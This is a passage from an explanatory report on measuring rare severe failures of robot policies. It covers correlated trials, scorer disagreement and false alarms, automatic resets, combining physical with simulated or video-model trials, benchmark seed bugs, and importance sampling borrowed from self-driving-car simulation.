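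One researcher rebuilt the shared scenes in both laboratories. This kept differences between builders out of the comparison, so the study did not measure how much results change when two teams build the same scene from the same instructions. A buyer reproducing a seller's test would face that variation.

Random scenes are better than fixed ones for finding rare failures, but only if there are many of them. A robot that has no severe failures in eight random scenes could still, at 95% confidence, fail severely in up to 31% of scenes, however many attempts it makes in each.

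### Trials that share a session

Trials in the same session also depend on one another, and a formula shows how much information this costs. If each session contains m trials, and the results of any two trials in a session have correlation ρ, then n trials carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Statisticians call the divisor the design effect. With 200 trials in 10 sessions of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 200 trials are worth about 69.

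| Sessions × trials per session | Total trials | Effective trials (ρ = 0.1) | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 40 × 5 | 200 | 143 | 2.1% |
| 10 × 20 | 200 | 69 | 4.3% |
| 10 × 200 | 2,000 | 96 | 3.1% |

With ten sessions, even an unlimited number of trials would give no more information than 100 independent ones. A seller with a fixed number of trials should therefore spread them over many days, robots and operators.

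The formula is an approximation. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, warns that it is less informative when groups differ in size or results are correlated at several levels, which for a robot could be operator, day and station. Because the correlation is rarely known precisely, the guide recommends planning around the number of independent units. In its example, 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each unit, with a correlation of 0.6 within units, carry about as much information as 48 independent segments.

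When failures are rare, a test may record none, and then it can't show whether failures cluster. Gao and colleagues recommend estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, runs or sites instead of single trials. This works for ordinary success rates, but if the data contain no failures, neither does any resample, and the method returns an interval from 0% to 0% for the failure rate.

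An evaluator could estimate the correlation between trials in the same session from ordinary failures such as missed grasps, but severe failures may cluster more. If a crooked gripper makes the arm drop heavy objects all day, the correlation for that failure is close to 1. In that case, 200 trials run over ten sessions count as only ten independent trials, and seeing no failures gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

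### What counts as a success

Two evaluators can watch the same trial and correctly record different results if they follow different rules. Gläßer and colleagues count a drawer as open when it has moved at least 10 centimetres, but human evaluators in the study of automatic testing described below required only 1.5 centimetres. A robot that always pulls a drawer out by 5 centimetres would fail every trial under the first rule and pass every trial under the second. Of the 113 papers on robot hands that Abuelsamen reviewed, 98 state a criterion for success, and no two state the same one. One of those papers scored the same attempts under two sets of thresholds, and the largest difference in success rate was nearly 20 percentage points.

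Even a small change in the scoring rule can alter a ranking. *ArmnetBench v0.1* has a separate label for trials in which the robot reached the goal clumsily. ACT scores slightly higher than MolmoAct 2 if these trials count as failures (19.2% to 18.9%), but slightly lower if they count as successes (21.1% to 21.7%). The order of two such similar policies means little, but borderline cases would affect a failure rate of one in a thousand far more than they affect these figures.

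Evaluators have to define in advance which contacts count as collisions and how hard they must be. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, in safety tests of AI models, a stricter rule that also flags borderline cases gives a higher failure rate for the same system. Counting every unplanned touch would produce enough events to measure in a modest test, but converting the result into an injury rate would require knowing what share of touches injure someone.

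Having one person score every trial of a task makes comparisons more consistent, because a strict scorer lowers every policy's result on that task alike. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) assigned each task to one of three scorers, who had also written the scoring rules. The people running the trials did not know which policy was active. But when only one person scores each trial, that person's error rate remains unknown.

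### Checking the scores

In the Toyota study, Barreiros and colleagues measured how often evaluators disagreed. People who had not run the trials rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials. They disagreed with the original evaluators on success in 2.31% of cases and on 6.25% of the detailed rubric questions, such as whether the robot had dropped an apple. The researchers also compared each recorded success with the rubric answers for the same trial and corrected the records of five trials.

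The audit covered roughly 730 trials, so a disagreement rate of 2.31% corresponds to about 17 trials. For policies that succeed about half the time, these disagreements could shift the success rate by at most 2.3 points, much less than the uncertainty from 50 trials. But a policy that fails once in 1,000 trials would probably have at most one real failure in 730 trials, while the same disagreement rate would still produce about 17 disputed results.

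Clear outcomes are easier to score. *EndoRSI* (2026) tested policies for an endoscopy robot on artificial models and tissue specimens, and an outside evaluator's scores matched the original record on all 546 trials. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the two would differ in less than about 0.5% of trials, a limit five times the failure rate in the example. The comparison also did not cover emergency stops, which the study counted only from the live record because evaluators could not infer them from video.

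Severity is harder to judge. *RoboGrade* (2026) describes a human review of 756 recorded robot attempts that its screening rules had flagged as doubtful. The final labels matched the initial ones for severity of harm in 82% of these attempts and for task completion in 73%. The flagged attempts were the hardest to label, and reviewers changed nothing in 90% of another 400 attempts chosen at random from the rest. However, unusual events are the most likely to be flagged.

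### False alarms among rare failures

Suppose an evaluator records every true failure but also wrongly marks 1% of successes as failures. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1% then has a recorded failure rate of about 1.1%. On average, 1,000 trials would produce one real failure and about ten false alarms.

| True failure rate | Recorded failure rate | Share of recorded failures that are false |
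|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 99% |

However safe the policy is, its recorded failure rate cannot fall much below 1%. In general, if q is the true failure rate, s the share of true failures that the scorer records as failures (the sensitivity), and c the share of successes that the scorer records as successes (the specificity), the recorded rate is

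r = s × q + (1 − c) × (1 − q).

Solving for q gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI systems used as judges:

q = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With r = 1.1%, s = 100% and c = 99%, the formula returns the correct failure rate, 0.1%. In practice, evaluators have to estimate c by rechecking some trials, and when failures are rare, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on that estimate. If they recheck 300 true successes and find three false alarms, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to 0.9%. Estimating the false alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 rechecked successes, far more than the test contains.

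The same limit appears in other fields. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for rare harm to pregnant women, notes that uncertainty about specificity outweighs everything else for events this rare, and that the usual intervals are too narrow. When the recorded rate is lower than the false alarm rate, the correction formula gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, which in its case affects every recorded rate below 3.2%. A zero produced this way is not evidence that a robot is safe. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the scorer is weak, because the divisor s + c − 1 approaches zero.

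When failures are rare, a simpler remedy is for evaluators to review every recorded failure and discard the false alarms. In the example, that means watching 11 videos out of 1,000. This review does not catch failures that the scorer recorded as successes.

### Failures that nobody records

Missed failures make a policy look safer than it is. If a scorer catches a fraction s of failures and records none in n trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(n × s) instead of 3/n. After 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1% for a perfect scorer and 0.5% for one that catches a fifth of the failures.

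The second case is realistic for some automatic scorers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked conversations in which AI agents carried out transactions for customers. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem that people identified, and in one batch it reported no problems. The study concludes that a count of zero from such a judge cannot bound the true rate without separate human data, because the bound requires knowing s.

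Measuring s requires examples of failures, which are scarce when failures are rare. Evaluators could stage some. If a scorer catches all of 30 staged collisions, its sensitivity is at least 90% at 95% confidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 trials with no recorded failures rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. This assumes that the scorer catches real collisions as easily as staged ones, but staged collisions tend to be obvious.

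Scorers designed for robots do better. *PROVE* (2026), an automatic scorer for mobile robots, differed from human labels in 206 of 6,500 cases. It scored 160 of the 2,738 failures (5.8%) as successes and 46 of the 3,762 successes (1.2%) as failures. Most of the errors involved appliances that the robot switched on only briefly and doors that looked shut but were open by a few millimetres.

Most scoring errors in *PROVE* are failures scored as successes, but that depends on how often the tested policies fail. If a policy failed in 0.1% of trials, a scorer with the same error rates would record failures in 1.3% of trials, and 93% of those recorded failures would be false alarms. It would also miss about one real failure in 17, which would hardly change an upper bound on the failure rate if the missed failures were a random sample. The greater danger is that the scorer never catches a certain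 kind of failure, such as a collision that leaves no trace in the final image.

### Automatic resets and scoring

In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) automated both the resets and the scoring on low-cost robot arms. After each trial, a neural network answers a question about the camera image, such as "Is the drawer open?" A second learned policy then undoes the task, for instance by closing the drawer. Another network checks whether the reset worked. If it didn't, the system tries again, and it calls a person after several failed attempts. The team trained the scorer for each scene on about 1,000 images and the reset policy on 50 to 100 demonstrations, and required both to work more than 95% of the time.

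One robot completed about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 19 hours of such testing requires three minutes of human time, compared with about 16 hours for the same trials by hand, a reduction of more than 99%. Setting up a new task takes up to three hours of work. At this speed, the 2,995 trials without a failure needed to bound a failure rate at one in 1,000 would take three and a half days, and the 3 million needed for one in a million would take almost ten years.

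The automatic results correlated closely with those of human-run tests, with an average correlation of 0.94 across six policies and five tasks, using 50 trials for each combination. However, the automatic system tended to record more successes. It counted 408 in 1,500 trials, compared with 379 in the human-run tests, and gave the higher count in 10 of the 12 combinations where the two differed.

Failed resets can cause trials to be wrongly scored as successes. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials of putting a toy eggplant in a sink and found three that the system had wrongly counted as successes after a reset failed. If the eggplant is still in the sink from the previous trial, the next trial counts as a success whatever the robot does. This 6% error rate hardly affects a ranking of policies whose success rates range from 0% to 98%, but it is 60 times a failure rate of one in 1,000.

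In nine successive tests of one policy, run without a break at 50 trials each, success rates stayed within about 10 points of each other for the first seven tests and then fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to motors that overheated after about eight hours, and they now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. Repeating some of the tests two months later gave similar success rates, so gradual wear seems to have mattered less than overheating.

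For severe failures, the most important choice is which trials the system leaves out. In *AutoEval*, the robot arm often hit the scene hard enough to make a motor fail. The system restarts the motor, reruns the trial and calculates the success rate only from trials without motor failures. This is reasonable for measuring task skill, but it leaves those violent contacts out of the success rate. The system lists motor restarts separately in its report to the user, and a buyer worried about injuries should ask for that list first.

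## Combining a few physical trials with many simulated ones

Even with automatic resets and scoring, one robot would need almost ten years to complete three million trials. A simulator can run thousands of trials at once, without physical resets or the risk of injury. Some simulators calculate motion from the laws of mechanics, using 3D models of the robot and objects. Others use neural networks trained on video to generate the camera images that the robot's movements would produce. Both kinds make errors, so a simulated success rate can differ from the real one. Evaluators can correct for the average error with a small number of physical trials if they pair each one with a matching simulated trial.

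### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

The evaluator draws scenes at random and runs the policy in a simulated copy of each. In a few of those scenes, also chosen at random, the evaluator runs the physical robot as well. These pairs show how far off the simulator is on average, and the evaluator adds the difference to the result of the other simulated trials:

estimate = average of N simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over n pairs.

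Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is, because a simulator that is 10 points too optimistic produces an average correction of −10 points. Its variance is

σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n,

where σ_f² is the variance of the simulated scores and σ_d² the variance of the real-minus-simulated differences.

Suppose the evaluator runs 50 pairs with these results.

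| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation succeeds | 35 | 4 |
| Simulation fails | 1 | 10 |

The robot succeeded in 36 of the 50 scenes (72%) and the simulation in 39 (78%), so the correction is −6 points. If 1,600 of another 2,000 simulated trials succeed, the estimate is 80% − 6% = 74%. The per-scene differences between the two have a variance of 0.096, which gives a standard error of √(0.16/2,000 + 0.096/50), or 4.5 points. The 50 physical trials alone would give a standard error of 6.3 points, and it would take about 100 of them to reach 4.5.

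Adding more simulated trials would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Even with an unlimited number of simulated trials, the standard error would be 4.4 points.

*A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (2026) checked such estimates against a long physical test, in which the policy π0.5 grasped a letter-shaped object in 65% of 300 trials. Three separate sets of 20 physical trials gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%. Combining each set with its simulated counterparts and 1,000 further simulated trials gave 70%, 66% and 71%. The close agreement between the three combined estimates is probably partly luck. If the simulator and the robot disagreed in even one scene in ten, estimates from 20 pairs of physical and simulated trials would typically vary by about 7 percentage points.

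### SureSim

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies the method, under the name SureSim, to a physical robot arm. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They tested two policies, mostly on objects new to the policies. One was trained to put a tomato on a plate, and the other, π0, to put seven objects in a box. Both could receive partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

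A single simulated run often fails to match a physical one because a tiny change in position can alter the outcome. The researchers therefore averaged 20 simulated runs for each physical position, shifting the object within a two-centimetre square. They used WSR, the betting method described earlier, to compute the confidence interval.

Each test used 60 pairs. The savings are relative to the number of physical evaluations that would give an equally narrow interval without simulation.

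| Test | Average real score | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The intervals remained wide. For the tomato policy, each real score was an average over five positions, so 60 pairs required 300 physical runs. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 points.

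The guarantee also assumes that the additional simulated scenes come from the same distribution as the physical ones. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the SureSim experiments used additional objects from a separate digital library. In the test with four positions, π0's simulated score averaged 82% on copies of the physical objects and 77% on the library objects. If the library objects are harder, the combined estimate is about 5 points too low, and the confidence interval does not account for this bias.

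### Why weak correlation removes the saving

Simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. With ρ for the correlation between real and simulated scores, and σ_Y for the standard deviation of the real ones,

σ_d² = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f.

When real and simulated scores have equal variance, the method saves physical trials only if their correlation is above 0.5. Below that, the correction adds more noise than the simulator removes.

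When π0 started from the three easier positions, it almost always succeeded, and its few real failures were unrelated to the simulated ones. The differences between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores, so the combined estimate would have needed about twice as many physical trials to be as precise as an estimate from physical trials alone. This suggests that adding simulated trials may also reduce precision in safety testing, where policies should succeed almost every time.

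A tuned version of the method multiplies the simulator's contribution by a weight λ, which it estimates from the pairs. When the correlation is weak, λ should fall towards zero and leave only the physical result. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the developers' claim that this version always improves on physical data alone holds only for large samples, because a small number of pairs gives a poor estimate of λ. For the tuned version to help with normally distributed scores, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.14 for 50. The paper also found that using the same pairs to choose λ and to compute the interval tends to make the interval too narrow.

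*X4Val* (2026) calls pairing simulated trials with physical ones "challenging, if not impossible" for its block-stacking task. It instead trains a neural network on 5,000 simulated trials and then on 100 physical ones. The network's predictions reduced the variance of the estimated success rate, but they still depend on the simulated trials being informative about the physical ones.

### Simulators that generate video

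Building 3D models of every object takes a lot of work, and some things, such as cloth and people, are hard to model. Video models avoid this step. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, to a two-armed robot. The adapted model takes the current images from the robot's four cameras and a series of arm positions, and generates the next images. The policy uses those to compute its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

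The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 physical trials over the whole study. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low.

The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, soft toys or coloured cloths to the starting images, then rebuilt those scenes physically. For the best version of the policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object to handle would hurt performance most, followed by a new background, and that extra toys would hurt it least. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across these changes, but this is weak evidence because the team compared only a few kinds of change.

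Later video models matched physical rankings even more closely. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard across eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies, each with 90 physical trials.

A simulator's predicted success rates can correlate highly with the real ones and still be wrong. If it underestimates every policy's success rate by exactly 10 percentage points, the correlation is still 1. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in a simulator, ranked three policies correctly on two tasks but mostly gave success rates 7 to 14 points below the real ones. Video models can also overestimate success. In *DreamTrue* (2026), existing models generated videos of completed tasks after grasps that had failed. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that models trained mainly on successful demonstrations overestimate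 success, especially for weak policies. These two studies used a conventional simulator as the reference, so they do not show how large the error is on a physical robot.

An error of 7 percentage points is 70 times the failure rate of a policy that fails once in 1,000 trials. Paired trials can correct an average error of that size, but only if the simulator also helps predict the outcomes of individual trials.

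### Matching averages without matching trials

A simulator can estimate a policy's success rate correctly and still mispredict which trials succeed. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) compared generated videos with 105 physical trials of seven policies. The published agreement scores imply these counts.

| | Robot succeeded | Robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| Video showed success | 3 | 7 |
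| Video showed failure | 6 | 89 |

The overall success rates were close, at 9.5% in the videos and 8.6% on the robots, and the individual policies' success rates in the two settings were moderately correlated (0.61). But only 3 of the 10 trials that succeeded in the videos also succeeded on the robots.

For these trials, the variance of the real scores is 0.078 and that of the differences is 0.124. Using this simulator with the basic correction would therefore require about 58% more physical trials than not using it. Before running thousands of simulated trials, an evaluator should check how well simulated and real results agree on individual trials, because correlations between policies' success rates do not measure this.

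### Searching for unsafe behaviour

The Gemini study also used its simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. The team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as an instruction to pick up "the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle. In one video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. They rebuilt these scenes with physical props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot.

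This shows that a video simulator can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt. The study reports examples rather than counts, so it does not give a failure rate. Measuring the simulator's accuracy would require knowing how many of the hazards it predicted were false alarms and how often the robot behaved dangerously in scenes that looked safe in simulation. Estimating the rate of injuries in use would also require knowing how often the robot encounters such scenes, which a search for the worst cases does not measure.

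### What matching pairs show about rare failures

Suppose the robot and the simulation both succeed in all 50 paired trials, and the simulation also succeeds in 2,000 more. The estimated failure rate is zero. Its estimated standard error is also zero, for the same reason that the normal interval shrinks to a point after a test without failures.

A valid bound has to allow for failures that the simulator misses. The real failure rate is at most

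simulated failure rate + rate of scenes where the robot fails but the simulation succeeds.

The 50 pairs show only that the second rate is below 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Including the uncertainty about the simulated failure rate, and dividing the permitted error between the two, gives a bound of about 6.3%. Adding the 2,000 simulated trials therefore gives a slightly worse bound than the 5.8% from the 50 physical trials alone, and even two million simulated trials would not bring it below 5.8%.

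Any claim about rarer failures then rests on the simulator alone. Policy A in the earlier example injures someone once in 10,000 attempts. If the simulator misses all of those injuries, 50 pairs still have a 99.5% chance of showing no disagreement. Bounding the rate of missed failures at one in 1,000 takes 2,995 pairs without a disagreement, which is as many physical trials as testing without a simulator would take.

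Tuning the weight λ does not solve this problem. If the robot never fails in the paired trials, its scores do not vary, so their estimated covariance with the simulated scores is zero. This makes λ zero, and the simulated trials then have no effect on the estimate.

In principle, an excellent simulator could still help. When failures are rare, the variance of the real scores is roughly the failure rate, and the variance of the differences between real and simulated scores is roughly the rate of missed failures plus the rate of false alarms. Simulation therefore saves physical trials only if its correct failure predictions outnumber its false alarms. For a robot that fails once in 1,000 trials, a simulator that predicts 90% of the failures and never raises a false alarm would cut the number of physical trials needed for a given precision to a tenth. If it also raised a false alarm in 1% of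 scenes, evaluators would need about ten times as many physical trials as without simulation. Evaluators need real failures to find out which kind of simulator they have, and collecting ten would take about 10,000 physical trials.

### Contact, breakage and people

The events that matter most for safety are among the hardest to simulate. Abuelsamen explains that the equations of motion change abruptly whenever a finger touches or releases an object. Even for a rigid rod sliding on rough ground, the standard equations sometimes have no consistent solution and sometimes have several. Simulators solve the equations approximately and let solid objects overlap slightly. Abuelsamen reviewed research on robot hands and found few reported measurements of this overlap, none of which came from the physics that had produced the robot's motion.

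Video models also make errors when simulating contact. In one of the Gemini study's videos, a new object spontaneously appears while the gripper is handling another. The study lists contact with small objects as a remaining weakness. Its videos are also only eight seconds long, too short to show a battery that starts smouldering several minutes after the robot crushed it.

A simulated scene can look realistic even when its physical properties are badly wrong. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined seven widely used simulated benchmarks and found a hammer that weighed 1 gram instead of 600. When they corrected the masses in that task, π0.5's success rate fell from 79% to 27%. Such a drop can come partly from training on demonstrations with the wrong masses. In another task, placing a fan, retraining with the correct mass raised success from 38% to 53%. The wrong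 mass also makes the hammer seem less dangerous than it is, because a 1-gram hammer carries one six-hundredth of the energy of a real one at the same speed.

Simulated trials can easily omit breakage. Many robot simulators treat objects as rigid, so a glass stays intact however hard the gripper squeezes it. A video model could in principle generate a shattering glass, but robot training data probably contain few accidents. Veo's developers also removed unsafe content from its general training videos, which may have made footage of injuries even rarer.

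Simulations of people are harder to check than simulations of objects because people react. Evaluators can use a physical prop to confirm that an arm will hit a hand lying in its path, but not to learn whether a person would pull the hand away, grab the object or reach in again after the robot stops. They cannot safely collect many paired trials of these situations, so the simulator's predictions about human reactions are likely to have the least physical evidence.

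### Identical seeds and different scenes

Paired trials also require the simulator to reproduce a chosen scene. Simulators normally do this with a seed, a number that determines the random choices in a trial. Chen and colleagues found that the same seed does not always produce the same test.

- In RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the same scene can come with different instructions, and the positions of clutter can depend on how many trials ran before.
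- VLABench does not pass the requested seed to the program that generates its scenes.
- In RoboCasa, a kitchen benchmark, two runs with the same starting seed can have different scenes for the same trial number. Reloading a saved success can even produce a failure, because the scoring program still uses target positions from another scene.

These were among 22 bugs in the seven benchmarks. Fixing the bugs raised π0.5's success rate on one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%. Chen and colleagues, who were comparing π0.5 with faster versions of itself, measured success only in simulation, so their results do not show how the bugs affect agreement between simulated and physical success rates.

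A lax scoring rule can also count a dangerous event as a success. In a RoboTwin task, the robot has to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin. In one trial it knocked the bottle off the table without grasping it, and the scoring program recorded a success because the bottle rolled into the area that the program checks.

If a seed produces the wrong scene, the evaluator compares a physical trial with an unrelated simulated one. When the wrong scene is another random draw, the combined estimate is still right on average, but the correlation that reduces the number of physical trials needed disappears. When the error favours easier or harder scenes, the estimate can also be biased. Evaluators should therefore record the object positions and the instruction from the simulated trial in each pair and check them against the physical scene.

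## Testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur

Tests for rare failures take so long because most trials, physical or simulated, happen in conditions where nothing goes wrong. If the buyer suspects that glass bottles will cause failures, it makes sense to put them in the bin on purpose. This produces failures quickly, but the robot will fail far more often in the test than in the warehouse. Evaluators can correct for this if they know how often each condition occurs in use.

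### Finding failures and measuring how often they happen

Stress testing looks for conditions in which a robot fails, usually so that developers can fix the problem. It is also called red teaming when the testers act like adversaries. Suppose a red team finds twelve scenes in which the arm strikes a dummy hand. The robot is unusable if each scene comes up once a day in the warehouse, but it may be safer than a forklift if each comes up once a century. The list of scenes doesn't include how often they occur, so it can't give a failure rate. It also leaves out every danger that the team didn't think of.

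*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate tests for how a self-driving car handles specific scenarios and how often it crashes per mile. The first, the Driver Licensing Test, puts the car through 14 standard scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in, with extra cases at the dangerous end of each. In simulation, the open-source driving program Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios and crashed in 14 of the 46 cut-in cases. Most real cut-ins require little braking, so this 30% crash rate can't be used as an estimate for real roads. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason why a fixed set of scenarios cannot yield a crash rate. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate crashes per mile with a second test, in which the car drives through continuous simulated traffic.

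The hazard search in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, described earlier, was even more selective, so it gives no failure rate either. An AI model kept only the generated scenes in which both the image and the instruction were needed to work out what was safe.

### Importance sampling

Let u(s) be the frequency of condition s in use, t(s) its frequency in the test, and f(s) the probability that the robot fails in it. The failure rate in use is

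Σ u(s) × f(s) = Σ t(s) × [u(s)/t(s)] × f(s).

The right-hand side is an average over the test's own mix of conditions, with every failure multiplied by the weight u(s)/t(s). After n trials, the estimate is therefore

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed trials) / n.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is right on average for any mix of test conditions, provided that every condition in which the robot can fail has some chance of appearing in the test. The mix does affect the variance, which is

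[Σ u(s)² × f(s)/t(s) − (failure rate)²] / n.

A condition adds a lot of variance if it is common in use and causes failures but rarely appears in the test. The variance is lowest when t(s) is proportional to u(s) × √f(s). Because f(s) is unknown before testing, evaluators have to choose the test mix by guessing where the robot is likely to fail.

Suppose one object in a thousand is a glass bottle, the robot drops and breaks 20% of the bottles it handles, and it never fails severely with anything else. Its severe failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000, so an ordinary test would produce one broken bottle every 5,000 trials on average. An evaluator who runs 50 trials and uses bottles in half of them can expect five broken bottles.

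| | Bottles | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts in use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of trials in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Expected severe failures in 25 trials | 5 | 0 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 5 × 0.002/50 = 0.0002 | 0 |

The estimate matches the true rate of 2 in 10,000. If each trial has an even chance of including a bottle, the variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 in 10,000. An ordinary test would need about 28,000 trials to be as precise. At three minutes per trial, that would take about 58 days of continuous running instead of two and a half hours.

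This saving depends on the assumption that other objects cause no severe failures. A single failure in the other 25 trials would add about 4 percentage points to the estimate, 200 times the rate from the bottles. If all 25 succeed, they show only that the failure rate with other objects is below 11.3%, at 95% confidence. A seller can honestly report an estimate of 2 in 10,000 from these trials, but the upper bound on the overall failure rate is still about 11%, unless the buyer has another reason to believe the remaining objects are safe.

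### A condition that nobody listed

Adding the hazard from an earlier example, in which a worker's hand reaches into the bin once in 10,000 attempts and the robot always strikes it, raises the true rate of severe failures to 3 in 10,000. If the evaluator did not plan for hands, one can appear only by chance in the 25 trials without bottles, which happens in about one test in 400. In all the other tests, the estimate stays at about 2 in 10,000, which is a third too low and leaves out all the injuries.

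The formula is still right on average, because a hand appears in one test in 400, and that test produces an estimate of about 4%, more than 100 times too high. Being right on average doesn't help someone who runs the test only once. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem either, since the evaluator calculates it from the broken bottles.

To rule out unsuspected dangers that cause more than one failure in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about 30,000 failure-free trials under ordinary conditions. Importance sampling does not reduce this number, because it speeds up only the measurement of dangers the evaluator already suspects.

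### Methods from road simulation

Much of the current method comes from research on self-driving cars, where crashes are rare but traffic records are plentiful. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues published dense reinforcement learning, which trains simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these are most likely to cause a crash. The training uses only the moments that matter for safety. The simulator records how much more likely it made each manoeuvre and gives any resulting crash proportionally less weight. Sun and colleagues use this technique in TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator, and report a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

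Each danger in TeraSim has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes up behind a much slower car may fail to brake, with a probability set so that overall crash rates match real records. In about 6,000 simulated runs, Sun and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, which is about 2,000 times the rate they used for human drivers, 1.86 crashes per million miles. Liu and colleagues used the same simulator and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles from about 3,500 runs, which is about 1,000 times their human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

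These results are a weak test of the method for rare failures, because Autoware crashed once every 240 to 330 miles, often enough that ordinary simulation would also have measured the rate easily. Sun and colleagues also gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding objects, so their estimate leaves out crashes caused by errors in reading camera images.

The simulated traffic itself is the more impressive achievement. Liu and colleagues checked that their simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, and the rate in five years of Michigan records was 3.00. For the cut-in scenario, they took the frequencies of different speeds and distances from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A warehouse is unlikely to have comparable records of how often people reach into bins.

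Continuous simulation can also reveal dangers that the tested system creates for itself. In one TeraSim run, a car cut in front of Autoware, which braked to a stop and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it. A list of dangerous scenarios might well include the cut-in but not the collision that followed.

### The criticality world model

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, July 2026) applies this approach to robots. The researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Dense-AI, including Feng, mainly wanted to collect training data in situations where a policy still fails, but they used the same tool to measure failure rates. The "criticality world model" is a small neural network, trained on the outcomes of earlier attempts, that takes the robot's situation and a possible disturbance and outputs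 a risk score. The score ranks situations by risk but is not an accurate probability. A poor score makes the estimated failure rate less precise but does not bias it, because the weights depend only on how often the software chose each disturbance.

The rarest failures in the study came from the Go2, a four-legged robot, walking over uneven ground in a physics simulator. At each step, the software scores 10,000 possible bumps and hollows that differ in distance, sideways position, radius and height. If the highest score is above 0.3, it picks the next bump or hollow with probability proportional to its score 99% of the time, and completely at random the other 1%. If no score is above 0.3, it always picks at random. The weight of a walk is the product of the weights of its steps. A walk counts as a failure if the robot falls, hits its body or thigh hard, gets stuck or runs out of time.

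| | Go2 | AgileX Piper arm |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Physical trials |
| Task | Walking over bumps | Putting a banana on a plate |
| Weighted trials of the original policy | 119,990 | 50 |
| Failure rate of the original policy | 0.0358% | 11.15% (95% interval 6.2–16.7%) |
| Failure rate after further training | 0.0147% | 3.72% (95% interval 1.3–6.6%) |

The Go2's original failure rate was thus about 3.6 in 10,000 walks. With random bumps, 119,990 walks would have produced about 43 failures. Risk-guided bumps produced at least 681, judging by a comparison of matching walks by the original and improved policies. The 95% intervals that He and colleagues calculated for the Go2 by resampling its walks appear only in a chart.

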